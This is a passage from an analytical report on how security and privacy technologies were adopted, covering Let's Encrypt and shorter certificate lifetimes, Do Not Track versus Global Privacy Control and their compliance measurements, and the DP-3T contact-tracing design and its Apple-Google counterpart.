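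ISRG left the client software to others. EFF wrote Certbot, which also edits the web server's settings. Portnoy and Warren (2026), in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites*, count nearly 50 million domains that rely on it. Hosting companies mattered more. By 2019, around 200 of them had built Let's Encrypt into their systems, and a plugin for cPanel, a control panel that many hosts use, accounted for about half of all domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate. Many of these sites' owners never had to ask for encryption because their host switched it on.

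### Why DANE went unused

DANE, short for DNS-based Authentication of Named Entities, had a similar aim. It lets a site's owner publish information about the site's key in DNS, the internet's directory of names, protected by digital signatures. A browser could then check the key without trusting a commercial authority. The IETF published DANE in 2012, three years before Let's Encrypt opened, but in 2019 Aas and colleagues reported that essentially no web servers used it and no major browser supported it.

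They acknowledge that DANE had other deficiencies but mainly blame a circular problem. A site gained nothing from DANE until browsers checked for it, and browser makers gained nothing from checking until sites used it. Meanwhile, every site needed an ordinary certificate. Let's Encrypt issued ordinary certificates, so a site could use one to encrypt connections with nearly every existing browser that same day, whatever other sites did.

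People who built Let's Encrypt wrote this account, which is a reason for some caution. But two of them had earlier worked on competing approaches that lost out. Richard Barnes, who helped write Let's Encrypt's software, wrote the IETF's 2011 document on what DANE should do. Eckersley proposed another alternative, Sovereign Keys, the same year, and it also needed browsers to change.

### Growth and cost

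By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names and had more certificates in force than all other authorities combined. But an issued certificate is not always in use. Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues (2016), in *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt*, tested early adopters and found that only about half of the active domains with a certificate presented a valid one when a browser would have asked for it.

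Let's Encrypt's users were mostly small sites. Among sites with HTTPS, it supplied certificates to 35% of the million most popular but only 5% of the top thousand.

The service has grown far faster than its costs, as figures from Let's Encrypt show:

| | 2015 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 4 | 8–9 | 12 |
| Annual budget | $1 million | $2.6 million | $4.5 million |
| Domains served | 300,000 | 63 million | 500 million |

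That comes to less than one cent per website a year. ISRG as a whole had 25 staff and a budget of $6.7 million in 2025. In 2018, companies provided 83% of its funding. Governments have since contributed too. In November 2026, Let's Encrypt (2026) announced a contract worth more than €1 million with Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. ISRG worries that people will take the service for granted because they never have to think about it, and will stop paying for it.

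The number of websites Let's Encrypt serves rose from 492 million to 762 million during 2025, according to Aas's *A Note from our Executive Director* (2025). Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026) puts the number at over 750 million in November 2026, so growth may have paused. An outside count, W3Techs' *Percentages of websites using Let's Encrypt broken down by site elements* (2026), found Let's Encrypt on 63.8% of the websites whose certificate authority was known in March.

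### From a protocol to an industry rule

Let's Encrypt launched with its own version of ACME and then took it to the IETF, a standards body of the kind Signal's developers had preferred to avoid. The process improved the design. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues built a mathematical model of the protocol and found subtle weaknesses in how it authenticated requests, which the final version corrected. After a security review, clients also had to sign their requests for information, which anyone could previously have made.

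The IETF published the standard, RFC 8555, in March 2019, little more than three years after Let's Encrypt opened to the public. IETF's *ACME* (2019) reports that by then the certificate authorities BuyPass, Entrust, DigiCert and Sectigo had ACME services running or in development. These commercial rivals were copying Let's Encrypt's method, though not its price. The open standard also let others write clients for far more systems than ISRG could have supported itself.

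Automation remained optional, however, as long as certificates could last a year or more. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and companies whose software relies on certificates, sets the rules on how long they can last. Its members considered a cut in *Ballot SC22* (CA/Browser Forum, 2019). *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* (Ristić, 2025) recounts that the authorities would not agree to shorter lifetimes, so Apple imposed its own limit of 398 days in 2020. The authorities had to comply because iPhones would reject certificates that exceeded the limit. Apple was acting as a gatekeeper, a company whose decision determines what many others can use.

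In 2025 Apple proposed a much deeper cut, and this time it went through the Forum. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstentions. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. PostQuantum's *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out the maximum lifetimes:

- 200 days from 15 March 2026
- 100 days from 15 March 2027
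- 47 days from 15 March 2029

By 2029, certificate authorities will also have to recheck that an applicant controls a domain if their last check is more than ten days old. A company with hundreds of servers can barely manage to renew its certificates by hand now. With a 47-day limit, it would have to replace each one at least eight times a year.

The ballot's main arguments are that the information in a certificate goes out of date, that browsers can't reliably check whether an authority has revoked one, and that the web needs to be able to change its cryptography quickly. It lists better automation only as a secondary benefit, and the rule doesn't mention ACME. But the rule would have been very hard to pass if most sites had still renewed by hand. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) also notes that shorter lifetimes rely on widely available automatic renewal.

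Browser makers brought about the rule, which Let's Encrypt had made practical. The published votes include none from Let's Encrypt. Its own 90-day certificates will soon last longer than the rule allows, so it will cut the default to 64 days in February 2027 (Let's Encrypt, *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026) and to 45 days a year later. The commercial authorities have also found a way to profit from the change. In *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates* (2025), Sectigo, which sells software that automates certificates, welcomes the change as a spur to automation.

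TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority that abstained, thought the last step from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* quotes its warning that sites unable to automate might give up HTTPS. That could happen to some old or unusual systems. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) describes a new way to prove control of a domain for sites that struggle to give an ACME client access to their servers or DNS. It needs only one permanent DNS record.

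The need to change cryptography quickly has already become urgent. After a warning from the US National Security Agency in early December 2026, Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) brought forward its work on certificates that can resist quantum computers. It aims to offer them in early February 2027. Swapping in the new signatures one for one would slow connections and cause some to fail, so the design uses one signature for a whole batch of certificates. This time Let's Encrypt can't rely on existing browsers. Browser makers have to accept the new format, and ACME client maintainers have to support it. Its position is closer to DANE's than to its own at launch, though the quantum threat gives everyone a much stronger reason to adopt the change.

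### Who encrypted the web?

The global share of page loads using HTTPS rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years, and ISRG treats this as the best measure of its success. Let's Encrypt had a lot of help. The Snowden disclosures gave websites a reason to encrypt, as they had done for WhatsApp, and *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) traces the industry's efforts to publicity about surveillance and tampering. Google began to favour HTTPS sites in its search rankings, though only as "a very lightweight signal". The White House ordered federal websites to use HTTPS. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn people before they typed passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages. *HTTPS adoption has reached the tipping point* (Hunt, 2017) credited these warnings with part of the growth.

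The timing is ambiguous evidence of whether Let's Encrypt caused the growth in encrypted traffic. The IETF puts the encrypted share at under 30% in 2014, when ISRG announced the project, and APNIC's *HTTPS* (2016) puts it at 39.5% of Firefox page loads in December 2015, when the service opened to the public. If the two figures are comparable, the share rose by about ten percentage points before most sites could get a free certificate. But Helme's *The encrypted web is coming* found that growth sped up from about one percentage point every four months before the launch to about one a month after it.

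In 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued most of the web's valid certificates, but its certificates protected fewer than 4% of the new secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version. People spend most of their time on big sites, and most big sites bought theirs from other issuers. So Let's Encrypt's certificates cannot directly account for most of the rise in encrypted page loads, ISRG's favourite measure.

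Aas and colleagues also followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019. The number without encryption fell from about 62,000 to 20,000. Let's Encrypt served about 30,000 of the sites by the end, so other authorities would account for more than a quarter of the fall even if all 30,000 had been new to HTTPS. Many were not new, since the paper reports that three quarters of them had previously had a certificate from another authority.

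The case for Let's Encrypt is much stronger for small sites. In August 2017, 60% of the 10,000 most popular sites supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the rest of the top million. In *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018) found that adoption among smaller sites was associated with the cost of certificates and with whether the hosting company provided HTTPS free and automatically, but only weakly with the site's age. These are only correlations, but Let's Encrypt set out to remove both obstacles, and the large certificate authorities had shown no sign of doing so.

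The causes probably also reinforced each other. Google would have struggled to label millions of small sites insecure if the remedy had required $178 a year and an afternoon's work from each of them. Aas's view that Let's Encrypt played a leading role but "can't claim all the credit" seems about right.

### Phishing sites with valid certificates

The most common complaint about Let's Encrypt is that it helps criminals. Phishing sites imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. For years, browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any HTTPS site, which visitors could mistake for a sign that the site was trustworthy. Manousis and colleagues found early cases of Let's Encrypt certificates on malware sites and on domains that misspelled well-known names. They suggested that Let's Encrypt check for such signs before issuing a certificate. By 2019, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS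 by some measures, many with Let's Encrypt certificates.

Let's Encrypt once checked applicants against Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, but later stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that a certificate authority is poorly suited to policing content. It deals with a site only when it issues a certificate, and the pages can change the next day. It can only penalize a site by refusing a certificate for the whole domain, so a news site could lose its certificate over one infected advertisement. A browser can block just the dangerous page when someone tries to open it.

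This argument is convincing about what certificate authorities can see, but it doesn't settle whether free certificates made phishing easier. They must have made it a little easier by removing a payment and some effort. But certificates were available for as little as $5 before Let's Encrypt, and that price would not have stopped anyone who expected to empty a bank account. The padlock that browsers showed on encrypted sites was the more serious problem, and only browser makers could fix it. Once HTTPS was common enough, Chrome, Firefox and others began to mark unencrypted sites as unsafe instead of marking encrypted ones as secure.

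## Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

DANE went unused because browser makers and website owners each had to wait for the other. Do Not Track (DNT), the third security and privacy case, got past that obstacle. By the end of 2012 every major browser could send the DNT signal, but almost no advertising company acted on it.

Many web pages contain code from advertising companies, so a browser that opens the page contacts those companies too. The same companies have code on a great many sites, which lets them follow a person from one site to the next and build a record of what that person reads and buys. DNT asked them not to. Browsers send a few lines of text, called headers, with each page request, and DNT added one more:

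```
DNT: 1
```

Turning on Do Not Track sends companies a request not to track the user, but it doesn't block tracking. To honor the request, a company has to look for the header, decide what it means and give up some data. By contrast, a website that installs a Let's Encrypt certificate gets encrypted connections whether or not advertisers support encryption.

### From a Firefox add-on to a working group

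In 2007 a group of advocates asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, for a Do Not Track list modelled on the Do Not Call list for telephone sales. The list, which was never created, would have required advertisers to register the domains they used for tracking so that browsers could block them.

In July 2009, Sid Stamm helped the researcher Christopher Soghoian build a Firefox add-on that sent two headers, one refusing targeted advertising and one refusing tracking. *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* (Hoyt, 2020) quotes Soghoian's account. He wanted both headers because many advertising firms let people opt out of targeted advertisements but still tracked them. Stamm built the first prototype in a few minutes. Soghoian wrote in 2011 that the far harder question was what advertising networks would do when they received the header, and that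 none had agreed even to look for it.

The add-on attracted little interest until the FTC took up the idea. In a December 2010 report, FTC staff called the industry's attempts to regulate itself "too slow" and backed a single, uniform way for people to refuse tracking, which could come through legislation or "robust, enforceable self-regulation". Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, credit this report with making the major browser makers take DNT seriously. Firefox added the header, which Soghoian and Stamm had designed, in January 2011, followed by Internet Explorer in March, Safari in April and Chrome in November 2012.

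In September 2011, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, set up a Tracking Protection Working Group to settle what a website should do on receiving the header. The group included browser makers, advertising companies, academics and privacy advocates, and by March 2014 it had held 105 teleconferences. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, walked out in September 2013. The working group closed in January 2019, saying that too few organisations had deployed its work and that it saw no sign that browsers, advertising companies or anyone else planned to support it.

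*Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) found that only nine companies had ever publicly said they supported DNT. Twitter and Reddit honoured it for a while and then stopped. Yet in November 2018 the search company DuckDuckGo found that about 23% of American adults had DNT switched on, even though most websites ignored it.

### Why the advertising industry refused

The simplest explanation is that honoring DNT meant advertising companies had to stop collecting data they profited from and got nothing in return. The industry's trade body, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), said in response to the FTC's report that a mandate would amount to a government-sponsored "ad-blocking program".

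Tene and Hughes interviewed six people about the W3C talks and similar negotiations. One of them, the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff, thought industry would benefit most if the talks produced no agreement, because companies could keep tracking people while the talks continued. Jonathan Mayer, then a Stanford graduate student and an invited expert in the group, said that advertising groups had sent as many people as possible to make it very hard for the group to agree on anything they opposed. Large companies paid more than $68,000 to take part. Invited experts paid no fee, but many used their own time to argue with people whose employers paid them to be there.

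Hanff and Mayer opposed the industry, so they might be expected to say this. Some industry participants remembered it differently, though their explanation was also about money. They said they had worried less about the advocates than about rival companies using the standard to gain an advantage.

The negotiators also never agreed on what "tracking" meant. At a workshop in April 2011, participants hummed to show which definition they preferred, and the room split about evenly between all tracking, tracking for targeted advertising only, and something in between. They disagreed about whether a website's records of its own visitors counted. They also disagreed about whether scrambling the identifiers in data was enough to separate it from real people. Shane Wiley of Yahoo argued that it was, while Mayer and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten replied that the data was still personal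 if someone could work out whose it was. After more than two years, the group still had no complete definition of tracking. Reddit and Twitter later said they ignored DNT because there was no accepted standard.

This was a real difficulty, but it probably did not decide the outcome. The group eventually published a set of practices for complying with DNT, and companies did not adopt them. Companies that wanted to honour the signal also did not have to wait for the W3C, because EFF had its own definition. EFF's browser add-on, Privacy Badger, blocked companies that appeared to track people but unblocked any that posted a promise to respect DNT as EFF defined it. Hoyt reports that this incentive never caught on with advertisers.

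Microsoft announced in May 2012 that Internet Explorer 10 would send the DNT header unless the user turned it off. Advertising companies had been willing to discuss an opt-out because they expected most people to leave the setting alone, and now those people would be opting out by default. Internet Explorer had more than half of the desktop browser market in early 2014. Everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed described the decision as a disaster for the talks, and one participant said, "The trust was gone." Roy Fielding changed the Apache web server's code to discard the header when it came from Internet Explorer 10, reasoning that DNT was supposed to express a deliberate choice.

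Default encryption worked for WhatsApp because WhatsApp did the encrypting itself, whereas Microsoft turned on Do Not Track by default and relied on other companies to act on it at their own expense. The decision clearly damaged the negotiations. But Microsoft reversed it in April 2015, which removed advertisers' best reason for refusing to cooperate, and they still did not come back in the nearly four years before the group closed.

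The last explanation is that the threat of regulation faded. Browser makers had acted within months of the FTC's 2010 report. By 2012 the FTC was praising the industry's "significant progress", and the Obama administration's proposed privacy bill of rights never became law. California required websites only to disclose how they responded to DNT, so a site could comply by saying it ignored the signal. Tene and Hughes argue that without a law behind DNT, companies lost nothing by stalling. The evidence is mostly timing, but this explanation fits what happened before and after Microsoft's decision better than the others do. The cost of honoring DNT gave companies a motive to refuse, and no law required them to honor it.

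*What Rules the Internet?*, a study of the W3C's privacy work, quotes a December 2016 prediction by Aleecia McDonald, a former co-chair of the working group. At worst, she wrote, "the law itself will serve as the compliance spec." She thought companies would still need someone to translate the law into a form engineers could use, and that "reference implementations and source code would help".

### The same signal with a law behind it

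The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) took effect in January 2020. It gave Californians the right to tell a business not to sell their personal information, but using that right meant finding the correct link on one website after another. In October 2020 Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law and Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University published a draft of Global Privacy Control (GPC), which does it automatically. *Technical Report* (2025) lists their collaborators, including *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, Mozilla, DuckDuckGo, Consumer Reports and EFF. Technically the signal is almost the same as DNT:

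```
Sec-GPC: 1
```

GPC also sets a value that code on the page can read. More importantly, it asks a company not to sell or share personal information, terms that the CCPA defines, whereas DNT asked it not to "track". In January 2021, three months after the draft appeared, California's attorney general told businesses that they had to treat GPC as a legally binding opt-out.

This is close to what Pallas and colleagues hope for in "obligation through implementation", since a regulator told companies they could not ignore a tool that outsiders had published. But the tool did not create the obligation, because Californians already had the right to opt out. GPC gave them a practical way to use that right.

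The first penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics company Sephora paid $1.2 million and agreed to honour GPC signals. The attorney general had alleged that Sephora defined "sale" too narrowly and failed to treat the signals as opt-outs, according to Zucker-Scharff, Brookman and Zimmeck's *Global Privacy Control (GPC) Legal and Implementation Considerations Guide*.

Other states have followed California. *What to expect when you're expecting the Global Privacy Control* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that 23 states now have comprehensive privacy laws, and that more than half of them require or at least recommend that organisations respect such signals. Fewer have named GPC itself. In November 2025, *Technical Report* listed only California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey. Colorado keeps an official register of signals that businesses must obey, and GPC was the only entry in the first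 version, published in February 2024.

Colorado also wrote a rule on default settings, the issue that had wrecked the DNT talks. A general-purpose browser preinstalled on a device may not turn the signal on by default, but a product that people choose for its privacy features may.

So far, only some browsers have GPC built in, including Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo. California passed a law in 2025 that requires browsers to offer an opt-out signal, and the new settings are expected in 2027 (North Country Now, *New browser privacy settings are coming in 2027. Will websites listen?*, 2026). Browser makers are unlikely to build a separate version for one state, so people elsewhere should get the setting too. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) predicts that it will help people nationwide.

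California is also tightening the rules for websites. Since 1 January 2026, a site has had to confirm to visitors that it has honoured their signal. Grigsby (2026) complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many banners do this so confusingly that the confusion may be deliberate. On 4 December 2026, the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy (2026), opened a formal comment period on further rules. The agency's draft, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026), would require a business to apply the signal to any profile it has linked to the browser, even one without a name attached, and would bar it from demanding extra information first.

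### How many websites obey

Nobody outside a company can see whether it has stopped selling someone's data. Researchers therefore check privacy strings, the short codes that websites use to record a visitor's choice for advertising companies to read. They visit a site using an automated browser with GPC switched on and check whether the string records an opt-out.

Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues made an early measurement in August 2022 on sites with a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link (*Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, 2023). Hausladen, Wang and colleagues visited 11,708 sites three times and counted those that seemed to sell or share data and had at least one privacy string (*Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, 2025). A site passed only if every string it used recorded the opt-out. Aziz and Wilson visited 7,896 popular sites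 from California internet addresses and checked two IAB-designed strings, an older one and its replacement (*One String to Rule Them All*, 2026).

| Study | Date | Sites counted | Share that recorded the opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmeck and colleagues | August 2022 | Sites with a "Do Not Sell" link | 12% |
| Hausladen and colleagues | December 2023 | 3,226 | 44% |
| Hausladen and colleagues | February 2024 | 3,402 | 43% |
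| Hausladen and colleagues | April 2024 | 3,566 | 45% |
| Aziz and Wilson | August 2025 | 1,310 with the older IAB string | 47% |
| Aziz and Wilson | August 2025 | 1,092 with the newer IAB string | 47% |

Compliance seems to have risen a lot between 2022 and 2023 and then stayed at just under half. The size of the early rise is uncertain because the first two studies chose their sites differently. Zimmeck, who helped design GPC, worked on both studies, but Aziz and Wilson, at another university, got a figure similar to the second study's.

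These percentages could be too low, because about two thirds of the sites that seemed to sell or share data had no privacy string. Hausladen and colleagues could not count those sites, and some may honour GPC in another way. The percentages could also be too high, because a recorded opt-out has no effect if nobody reads it. Aziz and Wilson found that 83% of the advertising companies in their data never received either IAB string. They also counted tracking pixels, which are invisible images that record a visit. Whichever opt-out method the researchers used, only 5–7% of sites stopped loading these pixels altogether, and 29–38% loaded at least as many as before. Some of this tracking may be legal, because the CCPA lets a site keep passing data to contractors that are not allowed to use it for their own business.

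The website auditing company webXray got a harsher result. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) reports that webXray's March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites found Google ignoring the signal in 86% of cases. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that webXray markets its product to lawyers looking for privacy violations to sue over, which gives it a reason to find them.

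Some of the noncompliance is unintentional. In the study by Hausladen and colleagues, about two thirds of the sites that used a ready-made privacy cookie from OneTrust, a company that sells compliance software, recorded the opt-out in it. Among sites that used the IAB's newer string, which is much more complicated, 9% to 15% did. The IAB publishes no reference implementation of either of its strings, so each website has to write the code itself or buy it.

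One mistake in that code can affect many sites. Raptive, which manages 192 of the sites in the study, had put its check for GPC in the wrong file, so the check ran too late on a new visitor's first page. Raptive fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. Counting its sites as compliant would raise the April 2024 figure for the newer string from 15% to 36%. McDonald was right that companies would need working code as well as a law.

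### How good a natural experiment is it?

DNT and GPC are nearly the same header, but only GPC has legal force, so comparing them looks like a good natural experiment of its effect. Nine companies publicly supported DNT, while almost half of the websites that researchers could check recorded a GPC opt-out. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, concludes that GPC succeeds where DNT failed because regulators can enforce it, although adoption is still slow.

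A letter that Senator Ron Wyden sent to officials in ten states in August 2026 is further evidence that the law matters. According to Orrick's *Sen. Wyden urges states to enforce ‘Global Privacy Control’ signals* (2026), Wyden complained that many companies were undermining residents' rights by relying on flawed data about where users were. A company has little reason to look up a user's location before honouring GPC unless it wants to honour the signal only where the law requires it. This is a cleaner comparison than the one with DNT, because the signal, the company and the date are the same and only the user's apparent location differs.

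But the law alone did not lead many websites to adopt GPC. In February 2021, Hils and colleagues counted fewer than ten that had, although the CCPA had been in force for a year and the attorney general had just said that the signal was binding. The higher figures all date from after the Sephora settlement. Companies may have been responding to the first fine, or they may have needed time to write the code.

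Several other things had also changed since DNT:

- **The definition.** The CCPA defined "sale" and "sharing", so GPC's designers did not have to get advertisers to agree on the meaning of "tracking".
- **The negotiators.** Soltani and Zimmeck worked with publishers, browser makers and advocates. No big advertising network was among their listed partners, so none could hold up the draft.
- **The software.** By 2020 many websites were already using commercial software to manage visitors' consent, and its makers could add GPC for all their customers at once.
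- **The cost.** GPC asks for less than the broadest versions of DNT, since a site can still use what it learns about its own visitors. With fewer browsers offering the signal, obeying it has probably also cost advertisers less.

The first and third differences come largely from privacy laws, so they are part of how the law had its effect. The second and fourth are separate from the law. The comparison therefore supports the claim that legal force made a large difference, but it can't be used to measure that difference or to predict what AI safety law could do for a voluntary tool.

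Companies may also respond to a legal requirement with their own design instead of the outsiders'. When the GDPR required European websites to get consent for tracking, the IAB's European branch built its own signal, the Transparency and Consent Framework, which asks people in a banner on each website instead of letting them answer once in their browser. Hils and colleagues found that 684 advertising companies had registered for it by February 2021, while almost none had adopted DNT. GPC avoided being displaced in California and Colorado because officials there named it as a signal that businesses had to obey.

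California's browser law will soon let many more people send GPC without installing anything, so each company that honours it will lose more advertising data than it does now. If compliance still stays near half or improves, that will be much stronger evidence for the power of law than the comparison with DNT.

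## The DP-3T contact tracing design and Apple and Google's version of it

In April 2020, a week after European academics published DP-3T, a design for tracing COVID-19 infections by phone, Apple and Google announced a system that worked in much the same way. This fourth security and privacy case depended on only those two companies, whose operating systems run nearly all smartphones, whereas Global Privacy Control depends on thousands of websites choosing to obey it.

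That spring, health authorities were struggling to keep up with contact tracing, in which trained staff interview an infected person and warn the people that person has met. Interviews take time, and people can't name a stranger they sat beside on a train. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that about half of all transmission happened before the infected person had symptoms, so warnings had to go out fast. Phones could help, because most adults carry one and phones can detect each other over Bluetooth, a short-range radio. But a central record of who had been near whom would reveal affairs, journalists' sources and political meetings. In Singapore, the police later got access to data from the national tracing app.

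Troncoso and colleagues' white paper describes DP-3T, a design meant to send the warnings without creating the record. Carmela Troncoso of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, led a team from universities and research institutes across Europe. They released the first version on 3 April 2020, published working code, and revised the design as outsiders sent in comments.

### How a phone warns its owner

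Suppose Alice and Bob, who don't know each other, sit close together on a train on Tuesday, and Alice tests positive on Thursday. In the simplest version of DP-3T, their phones go through these steps:

1. **Daily key.** Alice's phone starts with a random secret key. Each day it puts the previous day's key through a one-way function, H, to get a new one, much like the Signal Protocol's symmetric-key ratchet. Tuesday's key therefore gives away Wednesday's but not Monday's.
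2. **Short-lived identifiers.** From each daily key (SK), the phone generates a list of random-looking identifiers (EphIDs). It broadcasts them over Bluetooth in random order, each for L minutes. If L is 15, it needs 96 a day.

```
SK_t = H(SK_(t-1))
EphID_1 || ... || EphID_n = PRG(PRF(SK_t, "broadcast key"))
n = (24 × 60) / L
```

3. **Listening.** Bob's phone stores each identifier it hears, with the date and the strength of the signal. It doesn't record where he was.
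4. **Upload.** After the health authority confirms Alice's diagnosis, she can tell her phone to upload the key for the first day on which she was probably contagious, say Monday. The phone then picks a new random key, so nobody can use the old one to follow her later broadcasts.
5. **Matching.** Bob's phone regularly downloads the keys of newly diagnosed people, regenerates their identifiers and looks for them among those it has stored. It finds Alice's from Tuesday, estimates how close the two phones were and for how long, and warns Bob if the risk is high.

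PRF and PRG are standard cryptographic functions whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The server only passes on keys, which take up 34 bytes per patient, and receives no data showing that Alice and Bob met.

Alice has less protection than Bob. Anyone can download her key and work out every identifier her phone has broadcast since Monday, so someone with Bluetooth receivers around a town could reconstruct some of her movements. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) objected that the protocol leaked too much about infected people. Troncoso and colleagues offered two other versions that leak less but make every phone download more data. Apple and Google's final design falls between them and the simplest version:

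| Design | What Alice's phone uploads | Which of her identifiers a stranger can link |
|---|---|---|
| DP-3T, low-cost | One key, for her first contagious day | All of them from that day until the upload |
| Apple and Google | A separate key for each day | Those from the same day |
| DP-3T, hybrid | A separate key for each window of, ideally, two or four hours | Those from the same window |
| DP-3T, unlinkable | A separate seed for each identifier, which the server publishes only in scrambled form | None |

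### The case for a central server

In a centralised design, the server creates the identifiers and records which phone each belongs to. When Alice tests positive, her phone uploads the identifiers it has received from nearby phones, and the server matches one of them to Bob's phone. As more people test positive, the server can build a map of who meets whom, including many people who were never ill.

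That map was also the appeal of collecting more data. Troncoso and colleagues accepted that contact data might be very valuable to epidemiologists, but thought an emergency was the wrong time to combine research with an untested technology. In May they removed research data sharing from their design. Ramesh Raskar, who led a tracing project at MIT, told Morris that apps which collected more data could show health authorities where infection rates were high (*Researchers working on ‘contact tracing’ say they welcome Apple and Google’s help*, 2020).

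There is also a privacy argument for central servers. If Bob's phone does the matching and he has the technical skill, he can find out exactly when he was near the infected person, and may then guess who it was. Troncoso and colleagues acknowledge that centralised designs can hide the time from him. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux (2022), in *SwissCovid in the Perspective of Its Goals*, quote an ethical analysis by White and van Basshuysen, who concluded that centralised systems "could minimise overall ethical risks".

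The legal scholars Lynskey and Michael Veale, who was one of DP-3T's designers, replied in *Supplementary Written Evidence* to the UK Parliament that decentralised systems could also supply data to epidemiologists and withdraw mistaken alerts. Which design better protects privacy depends largely on whether people have more reason to fear their neighbours or their government. A nosy neighbour can identify a few infected people, whereas a government that controls the server could study the contacts of a large part of the population.

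### How much Apple and Google took from DP-3T

The academics needed Apple's help from the start, because iPhones restrict how apps use Bluetooth in the background. According to AppleInsider's *Profile of Apple-Google contact tracing API reveals how project started*, which summarises a Swiss newspaper profile, Edouard Bugnion, a DP-3T team member who had co-founded the software company VMware, contacted Apple. Apple returned his call on 21 March, and he explained which restrictions it would have to relax. When Apple seemed likely to refuse on security grounds, he reached Myoung Cha, who ran its health strategy. By 5 April Apple was willing to commit resources if Google took part. On 10 April, Apple (2020) and Google announced their joint system, later called Exposure Notification.

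This suggests that the academics persuaded Apple, but both companies may already have been working toward a similar system. According to 9to5Mac's summary of a CNBC report, an Apple team was working on the problem when Bugnion's request arrived. Google employees had a similar project, codenamed Apollo, which they took to Dave Burke, a vice president in charge of Android.

Burke said that DP-3T had specifically inspired his team, and that it "gives the best privacy preserving aspects of the contacts tracing service". University College London's *Enabling privacy-preserving COVID-19 proximity tracing globally and protecting citizens from surveillance overreach* quotes him from the same CNBC report. The university wrote it to claim credit for Veale's research, but Burke had no obvious reason to exaggerate DP-3T's influence on his team.

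Other outside groups may also have influenced Apple and Google's design. Scott Leibrand, who co-founded the tracing project CoEpi, told Morris that several teams had independently developed "nearly identical" designs. Morris reported that it was unclear which of them had influenced the companies. Members of the TCN group, which included CoEpi, also worked with Apple and Google, according to VentureBeat's *Apple and Google build more privacy and flexibility into Bluetooth contact tracing* (2020).

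DP-3T's members have described their influence on the Apple-Google system in different ways. Lynskey and Veale told Parliament that the system was "based upon" DP-3T. Several of the designers later used the weaker phrase "heavily influenced", and added that other protocols from the same weeks were very similar.

The technical documents support the more modest claim. In Apple and Google's first specification, each phone derived its daily keys from one permanent key. On 24 April the companies switched to a new random key every day and began to encrypt some of the Bluetooth data. BNN Bloomberg's *Apple, Google boost privacy protections for contact tracing tool* says these changes followed discussions with governments and app developers. Troncoso and colleagues call the result very similar to their hybrid design, but that design first appeared in their revision of 25 May, a month after the companies'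 change. The similarity therefore doesn't show that Apple and Google copied the hybrid, and the academics may have learned from the companies.

DP-3T probably helped persuade Apple and Google to act and to keep the matching on people's phones. But with so many similar designs in circulation, they might well have built something like it anyway.

### What the companies changed

Apple and Google kept DP-3T's main protections. Phones generated their own keys, changed their identifiers often and did the matching themselves, and the server received no information about who had met whom.

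The main change was who controlled the system. Bugnion had asked Apple to relax its Bluetooth restrictions so that the academics' protocol could run inside an app. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux recount that Apple and Google instead built their own version into their operating systems and let apps use only that version. The companies allowed only public health authorities to use it, normally with one app per country. DP-3T's code was open, but Vaudenay and Vuagnoux complain that the companies' implementation was not.

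Health authorities could use only the information the operating system gave them, and early versions provided only summaries of each exposure. Epidemiologists in Switzerland, Spain, Portugal and Estonia wanted to add up a person's exposure over a whole day, which required a workaround that delayed some warnings by up to eight hours. Owners of older iPhones, such as the iPhone 6, had to wait about six months for support. The companies did respond to complaints. Google's *An update on Exposure Notifications* describes a later release that gave health authorities more control over what counted as a risky contact.

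This was level one of the levels of uptake set out earlier, since Apple and Google copied the idea and wrote their own code. Their system still reached far more phones than the academics could have reached alone. University College London estimates that it was available on about 94% of iPhones and 92% of Android devices, although people had to choose to use it.

### Germany, the United Kingdom and France

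DP-3T began inside a larger European project called PEPP-PT. *Demystifying COVID-19 digital contact tracing* (2020) describes DP-3T as a decentralised alternative that several PEPP-PT members created. The two groups split in early April after a dispute over the design. Several governments, including Germany's, at first supported PEPP-PT and planned to use central servers.

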